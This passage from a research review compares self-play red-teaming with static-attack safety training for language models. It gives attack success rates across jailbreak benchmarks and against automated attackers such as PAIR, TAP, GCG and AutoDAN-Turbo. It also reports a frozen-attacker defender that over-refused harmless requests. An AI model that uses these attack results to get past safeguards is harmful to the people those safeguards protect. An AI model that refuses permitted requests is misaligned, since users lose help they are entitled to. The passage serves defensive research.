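Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training on a fixed set of attacks. In both cases they added supervised examples of ordinary conversation, because reinforcement learning alone had made the models worse at following instructions. On the adversarial prompts in WildGuardTest, another safety benchmark, attacks on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded 16.9% of the time before training, 12.2% after training on the fixed attacks and 8.0% after self-play.

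The advantage depends on the benchmark. Each entry below gives the success rate after static training, then after self-play.

| Model | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.0%, 24.5% | 65.5%, 53.9% | 19.3%, 17.8% | 32.8%, 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.2%, 17.9% | 56.6%, 48.9% | 15.9%, 16.1% | 21.4%, 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 12.2%, 8.0% | 50.5%, 37.2% | 8.4%, 6.4% | 10.4%, 10.6% |
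| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.2%, 9.4% | 25.9%, 21.4% | 13.7%, 14.4% | 23.0%, 23.9% |

Self-play helped all four models on the first two benchmarks and none of them on DAN. The largest gains were on WildJailbreak, whose plain requests also served as seeds for training. Self-play may therefore have helped most against attacks similar to those in training.

Training time was nearly equal in at least one of these comparisons. When the supervised examples were included, training Llama-3.1-8B took 3 hours 32 minutes with self-play and 3 hours 35 minutes with static attacks. Without those examples, self-play took 44% to 48% longer because it also involved generating the attacks.

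A bigger concern is that Liu and colleagues used the same classifier, WildGuard, as the judge in training and in much of the evaluation. To check for overfitting, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with a different judge, and eight of eleven safety measures improved. Other groups later tested the released Self-RedTeam model with their own judges. The table gives the success rate before and after self-play.

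| Benchmark | Liu and colleagues | Paulus and colleagues, GPT-4o | Wen and colleagues, Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 30.3%, 17.9% | 38.6%, 22.0% | 36.5%, 25.5% |
| WildJailbreak | 86.4%, 48.9% | 69.6%, 41.1% | 70.1%, 44.2% |
| DAN | 39.0%, 22.2% | 36.3%, 36.3% | 32.7%, 32.3% |

The outside tests confirm substantial gains on WildGuardTest and WildJailbreak, but the gain on DAN disappears. Liu and colleagues averaged their results over three runs, so the released model may have been less robust than average on DAN.

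Two other experiments froze the attacker but left the rest of the training in place, with opposite effects on WildJailbreak. In AdvGame, freezing the attacker made the defender less robust, especially on WildJailbreak, where attacks succeeded 16.6% of the time, compared with 8.5% when the attacker was trained too. In MAGIC, freezing the attacker made the defender more robust on WildJailbreak, lowering the attack success rate from 19.8% to 12.7%, but the defender also refused more often. It answered 81.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a test of excessive refusal, compared with 94.5% for the fully trained version. Training the attacker in MAGIC therefore improved the balance between safety and helpfulness.

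Another difference is that MAGIC's frozen attacker had already learned to write jailbreaks from examples, whereas AdvGame's had learned only the required format. Training against a skilled frozen attacker may teach a defender much of what it needs, at least for fixed tests.

In OpenAI's comparison, the defender improved fastest and ended up most robust in self-play, where the attacker was trained too. Runs with frozen attackers did worse, even when those attackers could query the defender while writing their attacks. But self-play takes extra computation to train the attacker.

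### New attackers against the trained defenders

Static benchmarks cannot measure how exploitable a defender is, because their attacks do not adapt to it. Paulus et al. and Wen et al. both ran automated attackers against versions of Qwen2.5-7B, using harmful requests from HarmBench. Of these attackers, PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo write readable text, while GCG uses the model's gradients and often produces unreadable strings. The table's last column refers to AdvGame in the first three rows and MAGIC in the others.

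| Tested by | Attacker | Original model | Self-RedTeam | Their own defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulus and colleagues | PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| Paulus and colleagues | TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| Paulus and colleagues | GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| Wen and colleagues | PAIR | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
| Wen and colleagues | TAP | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| Wen and colleagues | GCG | 43.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% |
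| Wen and colleagues | AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |

Co-training made the models more robust to all these attackers. AdvGame's advantage over Self-RedTeam disappears against GCG, probably because AdvGame's training attacker wrote only natural language.

MAGIC's results show how much a fixed test can miss. Attacks from WildGuardTest succeeded against its defender only 2.3% of the time, but AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 54.7% of the time. In multi-turn conversations, at least one of ten attack strategies worked for 85.4% of harmful requests, compared with 94.9% for the original model. This last test is deliberately demanding, since one success in ten attempts is enough. The balance that the attacker and defender reached in training, if any, was therefore not an equilibrium against all attackers.

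These tests do not show whether co-training beats training on static data, because none of them includes a defender trained on static attacks. Liu and colleagues also report adaptive attacks only on the original and self-play models. After self-play, PAIR's success rate against Qwen2.5-14B fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, and a multi-turn attack's fell from 76% to 66%. Static training might have achieved part of that improvement.

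OpenAI used its attacker, GPT-Red, to train a production model. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red against earlier models, up to GPT-5.5, then added its attacks to the reinforcement learning for GPT-5.6. For one test, they trained on the weaker half of a set of attacks and held out the stronger half. They also held out entire kinds of tasks, such as agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each held-out group, and 89% in the group where it did best. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 directly in scenarios from a 2025 public competition, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded.

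On one difficult category of direct attacks, robustness rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. The gain is not due to GPT-Red alone, because there were several model versions between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had used attacks from GPT-Red's precursors since GPT-5.2.

GPT-Red had never trained against GPT-5.6, so its low success rate may understate what a new attacker could achieve. In Go, the final defender beat the earlier attackers but was still vulnerable to newly trained ones.
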